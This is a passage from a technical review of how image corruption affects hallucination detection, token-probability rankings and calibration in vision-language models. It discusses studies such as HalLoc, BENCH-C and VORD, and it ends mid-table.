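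These results concern the loss of the image rather than rank consistency. Cho and Kim compared two group averages at the extremes and did not follow individual pairs of words through increasing damage. In the simplified model above, a pair with a $w^*$ of 0.9 reverses under slight damage, and a pair with a $w^*$ of 0.1 reverses only when the image is almost gone. Both have reversed by the time the image is blank, so an experiment without the image cannot be used to distinguish a fragile ranking from a robust one.

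### Heavy noise and the written word

Shen and colleagues define visual dependence as the relative change in a written token's probability under heavy noise. This measure comes closer to the across-severity order. If the hypothesis held for most hallucinations, tokens for hallucinated objects should lose less probability than tokens for real ones.

The counts by Shen and colleagues give only partial support, because most objects, real or hallucinated, were image-invariant. The image-negative words, whose probabilities rose, were more often words that did not name objects. A rule that flagged only words whose probability rose clearly under noise would therefore miss most hallucinations.

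Shen and colleagues also report that around 95% of hallucinations lay within three tokens of an image-invariant token, while only about half lay that close to an image-positive one. They take this as evidence that language generation causes the hallucinations. The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most tokens were image-invariant. Even if only half of all tokens were image-invariant and these were scattered at random, more than 98% of tokens would have one within three places. Repeating the count for mentions of real objects would show whether hallucinations differ from them.

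Shen and colleagues' training experiments offer indirect evidence. When they gave image-negative tokens more weight during fine-tuning, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell in all five combinations of model and training data. For LLaVA-v1.5-7b trained on detailed descriptions, it fell from 54.2% to 51.2%. They say that giving more weight to image-positive tokens increases hallucination, but in their results it did so in only two of the five combinations and reduced it in the other three. Visual dependence appears to have some connection to hallucination, but the sign of a token's visual dependence can't be treated as a label for hallucination.

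Rank consistency remains untested here as well, because Shen and colleagues did not record the probabilities of each word's rivals.

### Detectors that use probabilities or a blank image

Token probabilities do less well in long texts. Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, built a dataset of about 156,000 short answers, sentences and captions, most with hallucinations that GPT-4 had inserted into correct text. They tested how well LLaVA's log-probabilities identified the false tokens, compared with a detector they had trained for the task. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are false with the share of false tokens that are flagged.

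| Text | Share of words that are false | F1 if every word is flagged | F1, log-probability | F1, trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 91% | about 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sentences | 28% | about 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Captions | 5% | about 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

The third column, calculated from the second, changes the meaning of the first row. On short answers, flagging every word would do as well as either method, since nearly all the words are false. Park and colleagues interpret this row as evidence that both methods detect hallucinations well in short answers. On captions, the log-probabilities do better than flagging every word but much worse than the trained detector.

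LLaVA did not write these texts, so they are limited evidence about its own hallucinations. A word that GPT-4 inserted might have a low probability under LLaVA because of its style or because it fits the sentence poorly. On captions, the trained detector also did better without any internal vectors from a vision-language model, perhaps because the edits left traces in the text.

Chen and colleagues tested the models' own descriptions, and one of their checks supports the hypothesis better. They kept the descriptions but replaced each photograph with a plain grey image. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, low probability then identified hallucinations at or below chance. It had worked with the photographs, so replacing them must on the whole have lowered the probabilities of real words relative to those of hallucinated ones. But these words come from different positions and different descriptions, so the result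 does not show that candidates for the same position changed order.

In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) ran each question through a vision-language model twice, once with its image and once with a black rectangle of the same size. They then trained a detector, a small separate network, to predict from the model's internal vector whether its answer was correct. For questions the model had answered correctly, a ranking penalty pushed the detector to give higher confidence with the real image than with the black one.

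Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.786 with the ranking penalty and 0.753 without it. A separately tuned network of the same kind, trained without the extra penalties, reached 0.766, so tuning could account for 0.013 of the 0.033 difference. The network with the ranking penalty still outperformed the separately tuned one on all five models.

The penalty resembles the across-severity order, but it applies to the detector's confidence, not the vision-language model's token probabilities. The detector also uses only the real image after training, so it never measures how much a particular answer changes. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried other substitute images during training, including a blurred copy of the original, and the black image worked best on every measure. This result supports removing the image completely when training this kind of detector, but it does not show whether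 rankings under blur predict errors.

Their labels also concern correct answers rather than hallucinated mentions. Only 60 of the 30,514 test questions called for open-ended answers. They did test on POPE, but they report the smallest gains there and suggest that a detector can learn such yes/no questions largely from language priors.

*Grounding or Guessing?* (2025), a different paper with a similar title, studies hallucination in sign language translation. Its score for visual grounding had an AUROC up to 0.20 higher than scores based on entropy (how spread out the token probabilities are) or perplexity (how improbable the text is overall). This adds to the evidence that measuring visual dependence can reveal errors that ordinary uncertainty scores miss, though translating sign language is quite unlike describing a damaged photograph.

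### A word's position can pass for a visual signal

Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description. Chen and colleagues suggest that models name large, obvious objects first and small, harder-to-recognise ones later. They tested how well a word's position alone, counted in tokens from the start of the description, predicts hallucination.

| Signal | Average AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
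| Negative log-probability | 0.703 |
| Entropy | 0.719 |
| Position in the description | 0.797 |
| Best method using internal signals | 0.813 |

A detector without access to the photograph therefore outperforms both probability measures and nearly matches the best internal method. That internal method uses attention, which is how a model weights earlier tokens when it processes a new one. It adds up the attention from a word to the image, which seems like a direct measure of visual evidence.

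To test whether the method used position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object's mention, which moved the word closer to the start. They also tried replacing those sentences with text unrelated to the photograph, which left the word's position almost unchanged. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, they attribute about 93% of the resulting drop in the attention score to position. For a related method that uses attention to earlier words, the figure was 98%. Both methods also kept most of their performance when a grey image replaced the photograph.

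They then asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first. Hallucinations moved towards the start of the descriptions, and both attention methods fell to nearly random performance on LLaVA-1.5-13B. The methods' earlier success had depended largely on the usual order of a caption.

An ordering signal based on damaged images could have the same problem. Words near the end of a description have more text before them, which may make them more predictable and less sensitive to the image. They would then change less when the image is damaged, and they are also hallucinated more often. The signal could therefore appear to detect missing visual evidence when it mainly detects a word's position in the description.

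To avoid this, the experimenter can add position to both classifiers in step 4, or compare real and hallucinated mentions only within narrow ranges of position. The prompt that asks for small objects first provides an extra check. If the ordering signal no longer helps predict hallucination under that prompt, it was probably a proxy for position.

A signal that predicts hallucination less well than position can still improve detection when combined with it. Chen and colleagues combined position with all five internal methods, then added log-probability and entropy, the two weakest detectors on average. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the addition raised the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection for which chance equals the hallucination rate, from 0.66 to 0.71. They left out methods that need more than one run of the model, including those that compare an original image with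 an altered one, so it is still unknown how much such a comparison would add to this combination.

### Hallucinations that keep their rank

Any test of rank consistency will miss some hallucinations. If the preceding text makes "fork" the most probable word for a photograph without a fork, blurring the photograph should leave "fork" ranked first.

Chen and colleagues identified such cases by checking whether the model still predicted the same hallucinated word with a grey image. Where it did, top-1 agreement would be perfect. Probability-based detectors did worst compared with the internal methods in these cases, and for LLaVA-1.5-13B they trailed by between 0.12 and 0.24 in area under the precision-recall curve. On the other hallucinations, they did about as well as the internal methods.

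*Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty* treats this stability as a warning sign, which reverses the idea that a stable ranking indicates a trustworthy answer. The method removes the part of the image that matters for the question and measures how much the output distribution changes, on the hypothesis that it will change little when the answer is unreliable. *Linking Perception Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) similarly reports that models' confidence remains surprisingly stable when severe damage removes the visual evidence.

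A stable rank shows that a word does not depend much on the image, but this alone is weak evidence that the word is false, since text can make real objects predictable too. Suppose 22.8% of mentions are hallucinated, and that 80% of the hallucinated mentions and 60% of the real ones keep their rank when the image is corrupted (the 80% and 60% are invented). Only 28% of the mentions that keep their rank would then be hallucinated, slightly above the 22.8% among all mentions.

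False words can come from visual errors as well as from the language prior. *Mirage Probes* distinguishes answers that come from textual bias from answers based on false visual content in the model's internal representations. If the model represents a shadow as something like a cat, blurring the shadow could lower the probability of "cat", just as blurring a real cat would. A detector that treats falling probability as a sign of visual support would then miss the hallucination.

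### Rank changes that reflect proper doubt

A correct word can also drop in rank for good reason. If blur hides a frisbee, for example, "frisbee" should rank below words for things that are still visible.

The noise experiment in *HalLoc* illustrates how easily doubt about a corrupted image can look like hallucination. Park and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the parts of pictures that showed correctly described objects. The average hallucination probability from their trained detector rose from 19.70% to 19.99% with light noise and 20.81% with stronger noise, which they describe as a gradual increase in the likelihood of hallucinated tokens. However, these percentages come from a separate detector, not from the token probabilities of a vision-language model, so they don't show whether the ranking of any words changed. The words were also true of the original pictures, and a slightly higher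 score may be appropriate for an object that has become harder to see. The total rise of 1.1 points is small and was reported without an error range.

The experimenter needs a second label for whether the object is still recognisable at each corruption severity, to distinguish ranking failures from reasonable uncertainty. People who have not seen the clean photograph can provide this label by naming what they see in the corrupted one. If most of them can still name the frisbee but the model now ranks "frisbee" below "ball", the ranking has failed. The drop in rank is reasonable if hardly anyone can name the object.

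It also matters which tokens gain the lost probability. Suppose "bowl" falls from 0.80 to 0.30 because the photograph is too blurred to identify the object. Spreading the lost 0.50 across "dish", "plate" and "container" would express uncertainty about what the object is. But if almost all of it went to "fork", an unsupported claim would replace a justified loss of confidence, and greedy decoding would output "fork".

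## Testing whether ordering failures mean miscalibration

Changing the temperature can alter a model's calibration without changing its rankings, and a change in rankings does not by itself make a model miscalibrated. The two are linked only through the top-ranked answers, because a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions cannot change unless some of those answers do.

### Why order and calibration can come apart

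Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, each with a confidence of 0.80, and gets 80 right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. The table gives four hypothetical results of corrupting the images.

| Result | Answers that change | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | none | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| C | 30, all from right to wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
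| D | 30, all from right to wrong | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

In B, the probabilities are too low, although every ranking could be intact. In C, 30 rankings have broken, but confidence has fallen by the same amount as accuracy, so the lower confidence is appropriate. Ordering failures and miscalibration occur together only in D.

Image corruption can improve calibration without changing any ranking. If a model is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.95, it becomes better calibrated when blur lowers its confidence to 0.80 and changes none of its answers. Reversals among lower-ranked answers don't affect expected calibration error (ECE), because ECE uses only the probability of the chosen answer.

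At severity 3 in the dog example, "wolf" has a probability of 0.40 and "dog" 0.34, so the order has changed and the answer is wrong. But both probabilities would be calibrated if 40% of photographs this unclear showed wolves and 34% showed dogs, and testing that requires more than one photograph.

### Ranking questions by confidence

Deciding when a model should abstain, or decline to answer, requires ranking questions, rather than words, by the model's confidence in its answers. Ideally, the wrong answers rank at the bottom. AUROC is the usual measure here too, with right and wrong answers replacing real and hallucinated mentions.

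Good calibration does not guarantee a useful ranking of questions. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence cannot help choose which questions to abstain on. If it instead gave 0.65 to every right answer and 0.55 to every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1, but its ECE would be 0.39 with bins 0.1 wide.

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) reports a case in which a model's stated confidence was well calibrated but ranked its answers poorly. The stated confidence, the number the model wrote when asked how sure it was, had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56. An internal confidence score from the same model had a worse ECE, 0.053, but a much better AUROC, 0.95, on the same answers.

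The same study tested abstention on damaged images. It set a threshold on the internal confidence of a model with 2 billion parameters so that the model answered 90% of questions about clean images, and 98% of those answers were right. With the same threshold, the model answered 48% of questions in severe low light and got 88% of those right. Under severe glare, it answered 65% and got 82% of those right. The model abstained more when the images were worse, but not enough to keep its error rate from rising. A model with 7 billion parameters gave no wrong answers and abstained instead.

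*CRS-Bench* (2026) gives further evidence that ranking and calibration can fail separately. It tested medical image encoders, which turn images into vectors for classification. On the skin image dataset ISIC, two encoders still separated the classes well when the images were corrupted, but their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094. Across 43 test conditions, loss of discrimination and loss of calibration correlated at 0.63, so one accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other. Rescaling the probabilities cut ECE by 54% to 77% in six tests but changed AUROC by only about 0.001. AUROC here measures how well an encoder ranks images against each other, so it does not measure whether the order of candidates within an image changed.

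### How BENCH-C was built

BENCH-C provides the most detailed evidence on option probabilities. Sui and colleagues took its multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks, which cover documents, charts, maps, street scenes, Lego puzzles and general visual understanding. They applied five severities of 19 types of corruption: five kinds of blur, four kinds of noise, four weather effects, three digital distortions, and changes to brightness, contrast and saturation.

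To find questions whose answers respond to damage, they had three small models, none of them among the 13 tested later, answer about 4,000 candidate questions. For each type of corruption, Sui and colleagues scored how inconsistent a model's answers were over the five severities:

$$\kappa = \frac{1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k^2}{1 - 1/K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $\pi_k$ is the share of answers that are option $k$. If a model answers "dog" three times and "wolf" twice on a four-option question, the score is (1 − 0.36 − 0.16)/0.75 = 0.64. The score is 0 if the answer never changes. They dropped questions that scored 0 throughout, then selected 849 of the rest based on inconsistency and variety of content.

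This selection makes differences between models easier to see but inflates every failure rate. The 13 models tested are open, were released in 2024 and 2025, and have about 6 to 16 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

### The Robustness Alignment Score

RAS combines two changes between the clean and the damaged image. The entropy shift measures whether the distribution over the $K$ options has become flatter or sharper:

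$$S(p) = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k)\ln p(k), \qquad \Delta S = S(p_s) - S(p_0)$$

$S$ is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when the options share it equally. A positive $\Delta S$ therefore means a flatter distribution.

The alignment shift compares confidence with correctness. Let $r_s$ be 1 if the top option at severity $s$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$C_s = \bigl|\,r_s - \max_k p_s(k)\bigr|, \qquad \Delta C = C_s - C_0$$

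A right answer with a confidence of 0.60 has a gap $C$ of 0.40, and a wrong answer with the same confidence has a gap of 0.60. RAS puts the two shifts together, with $[x]_+$ meaning $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

Values range from −2 to 1, and higher is better. The middle term penalises overconfidence, when alignment gets worse while the distribution sharpens. The last term penalises hesitation, when alignment improves while the distribution flattens.

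The table shows the results of these formulas for the dog example, along with the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the option probabilities and the truth (1 for "dog", 0 for the others), so lower is better.

| Image | Top word | Confidence | $C$ | $\Delta C$ | $\Delta S$ | RAS | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | dog | 0.60 | 0.40 | | | | 0.22 |
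| Severity 1 | dog | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| Severity 2 | dog | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.16 | 0.45 |
| Severity 3 | wolf | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Severity 4 | dog | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.16 | −0.22 | 0.53 |
| Severity 5 | wolf | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.89 |

At severity 2, the order is intact and the answer is right, but RAS is −0.16. At severity 3, "wolf" ranks above "dog", and RAS rises to 0. The two severities with a wrong answer have the best RAS values in the table.

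The cause is the gap $C$. The clean answer is right with a confidence of 0.60, so the gap is 0.40. At severity 3 the answer is wrong with a confidence of 0.40, so the gap is again 0.40 and RAS does not change. Whenever confidence is below 0.5, a wrong answer has a smaller gap than a right answer with the same confidence. If "dog" and "wolf" were nearly tied at 0.37, the gap would drop from 0.63 to 0.37 when "wolf" became the top answer. The Brier score does not have this problem, and the score worsens between severities 2 and 3.

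RAS also ignores the order of the options below the top. Suppose "wolf" and "cat" traded their clean probabilities, so that "cat" had 0.20 and "wolf" 0.08. Three of the six pairs would reverse, so tau would be 0. Entropy, confidence and correctness would stay the same, so RAS would be 0. BENCH-C doesn't report a rank correlation over all the options, which could reveal such a change.

$C$ can improve when calibration gets worse, which is a harder problem for testing miscalibration. A model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, and its average gap is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If its confidence were always 1.00, its average gap would fall to 0.30, but its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.30.

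RAS can therefore penalise a model for becoming less confident when it should. Suppose corruption lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 60% and its confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.60. ECE is 0 in both cases, but the average gap grows from 0.18 to 0.48, so the average RAS is −0.30 or lower. Sui and colleagues say that their alignment measure, unlike ECE, does not estimate calibration over a population. A negative RAS is better read as a loss of support for correct answers than as evidence of miscalibration.

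### Four correctness states

Sui and colleagues divide all pairs of clean and damaged images by whether the model's answers were right.

| Clean answer → damaged answer | Share of pairs | $\Delta C$ | $\Delta S$ | Mean RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right → right | 39.91% | 0.019 | 0.029 | −0.019 |
| right → wrong | 12.04% | 0.679 | 0.106 | −0.709 |
| wrong → right | 4.82% | −0.516 | 0.012 | 0.462 |
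| wrong → wrong | 43.23% | −0.006 | 0.012 | −0.021 |

The average RAS across the four states, weighted by their shares, is −0.080. Pairs in which the answer changed between right and wrong account for 79% of that average, although they make up 17% of the pairs. So RAS also detects changes in pairs where the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, but these changes are small on average.

In the wrong-to-wrong state, alignment improved slightly but RAS was still negative, so the two penalties outweighed the improvement. One of them applies when a model becomes less confident in a wrong answer and its distribution flattens, which is the desired behavior.

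The table also allows a rough check on whether ordering failures and overconfidence occur together. When a right answer with confidence $p$ changes to a wrong one with confidence $q$, the gap goes from $1-p$ to $q$, so $\Delta C = p + q - 1$. Since the average $\Delta C$ was 0.679 and $p$ cannot exceed 1, the models' average confidence in the new wrong answers was at least 0.679. By the same reasoning, for answers that changed from wrong to right, average confidence in the original wrong answers was at least 0.516.

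Even a calibrated model is sometimes confidently wrong, so confident wrong answers alone are weak evidence of miscalibration. A fairer check includes every changed answer. On average over the 13 models, the top option changed in 23.8% of pairs, including about 6.9% in which one wrong answer replaced another. Only 20% of the changed answers were right. Their average confidence was at least 0.45, even counting wrong answers that replaced other wrong answers as having zero confidence. The models were therefore overconfident by at least 0.24 on average when corruption changed their answers.

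That still does not show that ordering failures are a particular sign of miscalibration. The models may also have been overconfident about the answers that did not change, which were right only 52% of the time. The published averages do not include the confidence data needed to compare these answers with the ones that changed.

Grouping the pairs by the direction of the two shifts gives a similar result. Alignment worsened in about half of them. In 28.36% of all pairs, it worsened while the distribution flattened, and much of this may be appropriate uncertainty. In 22.58%, it worsened while the distribution sharpened, with an average RAS of −0.227. These cases are more worrying because the model became more certain with a worse image.

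As severity increased, RAS worsened for questions the models had first answered correctly and improved for those they had first got wrong. Sui and colleagues interpret the gains as instability rather than real correction. Chance alone would produce some of them, since a model reduced to guessing among four options would get about a quarter of its original mistakes right.

### What RAS adds to accuracy

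Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on damaged images, at 0.552, and the worst RAS, at −0.118. Emu3-Chat had the lowest accuracy, at 0.311, and the second-best RAS, at −0.057. The two measures can rank models differently because RAS measures the change from clean to damaged images, while this accuracy is measured on damaged images alone. Qwen2.5-VL was right most often on the clean images, so its performance had the most room to fall. Across the 13 models, clean accuracy and RAS have a rank correlation of about −0.79.

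Comparing RAS with the change in accuracy is fairer, and these two rankings differ by at most two places for any model, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. The formula should produce this close agreement for very confident models. When confidence is near 1, the gap $C$ is close to 0 for a right answer and close to 1 for a wrong one, so its average is nearly the error rate.

The remaining differences can still be informative. Falcon2-VLM lost less accuracy than mPLUG-Owl3 (0.040 against 0.049) but had a worse RAS (−0.058 against −0.049). Sui and colleagues attribute this to mPLUG-Owl3's better-supported corrections. They recommend using such differences to diagnose models rather than to build a replacement leaderboard.

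### Stated confidence on damaged images

Before this work on option probabilities, researchers had studied calibration under image corruption using models' stated confidence. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all long since superseded. They had no access to the token probabilities, so they asked each model to rate its confidence from 0% to 100%. The images had Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five severities.

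On 36 easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the corruption became more severe, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose for every model and corruption, though only a little for blur and compression. ECE rose more clearly on 29 deliberately tricky questions about scenes in Japan. The models mostly stated a confidence between 80% and 100% even when their accuracy was much lower. For 13 counting questions, they had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the right number. In most cases, less than 25% of the ranges contained it.

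Borszukovszki and colleagues checked more than 3,700 answers by hand, which limited the number of questions. ECE is biased upwards in such small samples. With 36 answers, all at a confidence of 0.80, a perfectly calibrated model would still show an average ECE of about 0.05 by chance. This bias would not explain a steady rise in ECE with severity, but it makes small differences between models doubtful.

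Refusals also complicate the comparison. Refusing to identify an unreadable picture is reasonable, but the experiment left refused questions out of the ECE calculation. On the tricky questions, GPT-4 Vision had the lowest ECE, and it refused much more often than on the easy ones.

A model states one confidence number for one answer, so stated confidence has no order within an image to test. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence with the average probability of the answer's tokens, using 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers, and six kinds of corruption at three severities. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition.

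Token probability ranked the answers much better than stated confidence did. Under strong glare, where the model made 13 errors, the AUROC was 0.91 for token probability and 0.69 for stated confidence. Under strong motion blur, with seven errors, the figures were 0.96 and 0.57. Some of the other comparisons are far weaker than their confidence intervals suggest. On clean images, the model was right 99% of the time, so the reported AUROC of 0.92 depends on a single wrong answer.

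Severe low light clearly produced both an ordering failure and miscalibration. The model's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, so at least 77 of its 100 answers must have changed. Its average token probability fell by only 0.057, and ECE reached 0.606. Ferdous did not check whether people could still recognise the food, but the model's confidence was wrong either way. If people could recognise the food, the model failed to identify it, and if they could not, its confidence should have dropped to about 0.25. SmolVLM, the other model in the study, also failed in this condition, with an accuracy of 0.42 and an average token probability of 0.838.

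Ferdous also tried to correct Qwen2-VL's stated confidence with a temperature of 0.50, fitted on clean images. ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean images but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. Ferdous explains that rescaling a nearly constant number cannot add information. A simpler reason is also that the model had been slightly underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence, whereas dark images needed it lowered. Setting every confidence to 0.22 would have brought ECE in the dark close to zero but would not have helped anyone decide which answers to trust.

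### Calibration in newer models

Image corruption may account for only a small part of a model's miscalibration. In *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) measured stated confidence on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using eight ImageNet-C corruptions. The table gives their results for models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

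| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, severe damage | ECE, clean | ECE, severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 0.437 | 0.436 | 0.354 | 0.364 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.527 | 0.500 | 0.319 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.630 | 0.618 | 0.323 | 0.340 |

ECE was above 0.3 before the images were corrupted, and corruption raised it by no more than 0.023. Accuracy hardly fell either, perhaps because many of these questions depend little on fine visual detail. An experimenter who measured ECE only on corrupted images would wrongly attribute nearly all of it to corruption. *VL-Calibration* (2026) also found high ECE in tests without added corruption, including 0.388 for Qwen3-VL-30B with one method of obtaining confidence.

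Cui and colleagues also trained models to give their correct attempts at a question higher confidence than their incorrect ones. This raised average ECE from 0.329 to 0.340 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 0.330 to 0.340 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but lowered it in InternVL-3.5-8B. The Qwen results appear to show that better ordering came with slightly worse calibration, but they need an independent rerun before they count as evidence. In both Qwen models, accuracy rose by exactly 0.030 and ECE by exactly 0.010 at every level of damage reported, and separate measurements rarely match so closely.

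ECE rises more on harder tests, but the cause is then less clear. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four open models on clean questions and under stress that combined blurred and cropped images with misleading documents. Accuracy was 92.5% to 94.2% on clean questions and 41.3% to 59.9% under stress, where ECE was between 0.156 and 0.303. Because the stressors were combined, these figures do not isolate the effect of image damage. Under stress, InternVL3 was more accurate than Qwen2-VL (59.9% against 54.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.21 against 0.156).

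More capable models still lose accuracy under some kinds of image corruption. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 273 questions that combine text, pictures or video, and sound. Heavy visual noise lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 84.15% to 73.57%, while heavy defocus blur lowered it by only 0.45 percentage points. Noise is therefore more useful than defocus blur for testing whether such a model's confidence falls with its accuracy.

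### A direct test

To find out whether ordering failures indicate miscalibration, the experimenter can compare answers that have the same confidence. Each damaged image goes into one of two groups, depending on whether its within-image order matches the clean one. For each band of confidence $b$, the excess overconfidence after a violation is

$$E_b = \bigl[\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b\bigr]_{\text{order violated}} - \bigl[\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b\bigr]_{\text{order kept}}$$

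Suppose answers with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 have a mean confidence of 0.75 in both groups, but are right 72% of the time when the order is kept and 50% when it is not. Then $E_b$ is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22, and a violation indicates a risk of error that confidence alone does not reveal. If $E_b$ is near zero in every band, violations do not help predict errors once confidence is known. BENCH-C's option probabilities would be enough to run this test.

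The test has to include questions that the model got wrong on the clean image. If it includes only questions the model got right, every changed answer is wrong by definition, and $E_b$ will look large for any model.

Even with all questions included, a changed top answer will often be wrong simply because the corrupted image is harder to interpret than the clean one. It is more informative to keep only the pairs with the same top answer and test whether reversals among the other options predict errors. This test is also better suited to practical use, where there is usually no clean original and the experimenter would have to corrupt the available image further to see whether the ranking changes.

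Human judgements of whether a damaged image is still recognisable are useful here too. Kang and colleagues had annotators judge 19,944 damaged pictures, videos and sound clips, and kept the 16,049 that were still interpretable. For a ranking test, keeping the unreadable images as a separate group would be better than discarding them.

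## Enforcing an ordering during generation or training

A developer can enforce an expected order of token probabilities by removing tokens that violate it during generation or by penalising violations during training. Neo and Chen tried both with VORD. Their decoding method builds on an earlier one that also compares the model's outputs for a clean image and an altered copy.

### Visual contrastive decoding

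Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), by Leng and colleagues, runs the model twice for every word, once with the clean image and once with a noisy copy. They expect the noise to strengthen the language prior's influence, so subtracting the noisy result should remove some of that influence. With $z_0(a)$ and $z_s(a)$ for the logits of word $a$ given the clean and the altered image, the new logit is

$$z_{\mathrm{VCD}}(a) = (1+\alpha)\,z_0(a) - \alpha\,z_s(a)$$

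They set $\alpha$ to 1, which doubles the clean logit and subtracts the noisy one.

Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so VCD's effect on the relative probability of two words depends on which word's logit drops more under noise. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) state this condition in *CONCOR*. If $\Delta_a = z_0(a) - z_s(a)$ is the drop for word $a$, VCD changes the lead of $a$ over $b$ by $\alpha(\Delta_a - \Delta_b)$. The invented logits below are for a photograph of a meal with carrots but no fork.

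| Word | Clean | Noisy, case A | VCD, case A | Noisy, case B | VCD, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "carrot" (real) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| "fork" (absent) | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

In case A, noise lowers "carrot" more than "fork", and VCD moves "carrot" into first place. In case B, noise lowers "fork" more, and the lead of "fork", the absent object, grows from 0.5 to 1.5. VCD therefore helps only if noise usually lowers the scores of real objects more than those of absent ones.

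The subtraction can also promote absurd words. A word with a logit of −3 on the clean image and −12 on the noisy one would get a VCD logit of 6 and beat both words in the table. To prevent this, Leng and colleagues add a plausibility cut, which keeps a word only if

$$p_0(a) \ge \beta \max_b p_0(b)$$

With their $\beta$ of 0.1, if the most likely word has a probability of 0.60, the cutoff removes every word below 0.06. The cutoff uses only the clean image's probabilities.

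### VORD decoding step by step

VORD also runs the model on two images, but it deletes words instead of adjusting their logits. Neo and Chen describe a procedure with these steps:

1. Alter the image, usually by blending it with a second one (Mixup).
2. Calculate a margin $m$ from the angle between the vision encoder's feature vectors for the two images, $f(v)$ and $f(\hat v)$:

$$m = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{f(v)\cdot f(\hat v)}{\|f(v)\|\,\|f(\hat v)\|}\right)$$

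3. Run the model on both images with the same preceding text.
4. Keep word $a$ if $p_0(a) + m \ge p_s(a)$. Otherwise set its probability to zero.
5. Apply the plausibility cut, with $\beta = 0.2$.
6. Draw the next word from those that remain.

The margin is 0 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0.5 when they are at right angles. For Mixup it averaged 0.131, an angle of about 24 degrees. Some tolerance is needed because at least one word must gain probability whenever the two distributions differ.

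Unlike VCD, VORD keeps the within-image order of the words it does not reject. It also cannot reject a word the model is confident about. With a margin of 0.131, a word with a probability above 0.869 on the clean image would need a probability above 1 on the altered image to be rejected.

In open descriptions, much of the effect that seems to come from the ordering rule may come from the plausibility cut. For example, if the probability of "person" rises from 0.02 on the clean image to 0.10 on the altered one, the ordering rule accepts the word because a rise of 0.08 is within the margin. But if the top word has a clean probability of 0.40, the cut removes "person" because its clean probability of 0.02 is below 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08.

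### Two yes/no questions

The rule can produce a correct answer or a hallucination from nearly the same probabilities. Suppose "yes" and "no" share all the probability and the margin is 0.131.

| Object | "No", clean | "No", altered | Highest value allowed | VORD's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.681 | "yes", correct |
| Absent | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.831 | "yes", a hallucination |

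In both cases, the probability of "no" rises too far, so VORD rejects it. "Yes" loses probability and passes the plausibility cut, so it is the only possible answer. When the object is present, VORD corrects a mistake that greedy decoding would have made. When the object is absent, VORD is always wrong, whereas greedy decoding would have been right and sampling would have been right 70% of the time.

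The probability of "no" would naturally rise when the object is harder to see, whether or not it was in the original image, so the rule cannot distinguish these two cases.

### Results on POPE

Neo and Chen tested VORD decoding on POPE's yes/no questions, using photographs from MSCOCO, A-OKVQA and GQA. The table gives their averages for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent. POPE's ways of choosing absent objects include "popular", which picks frequent objects, and "adversarial", which picks objects that often appear with those shown.

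| Setting | Accuracy, sampling | Accuracy, VCD | Accuracy, VORD | ECE, sampling | ECE, VCD | ECE, VORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
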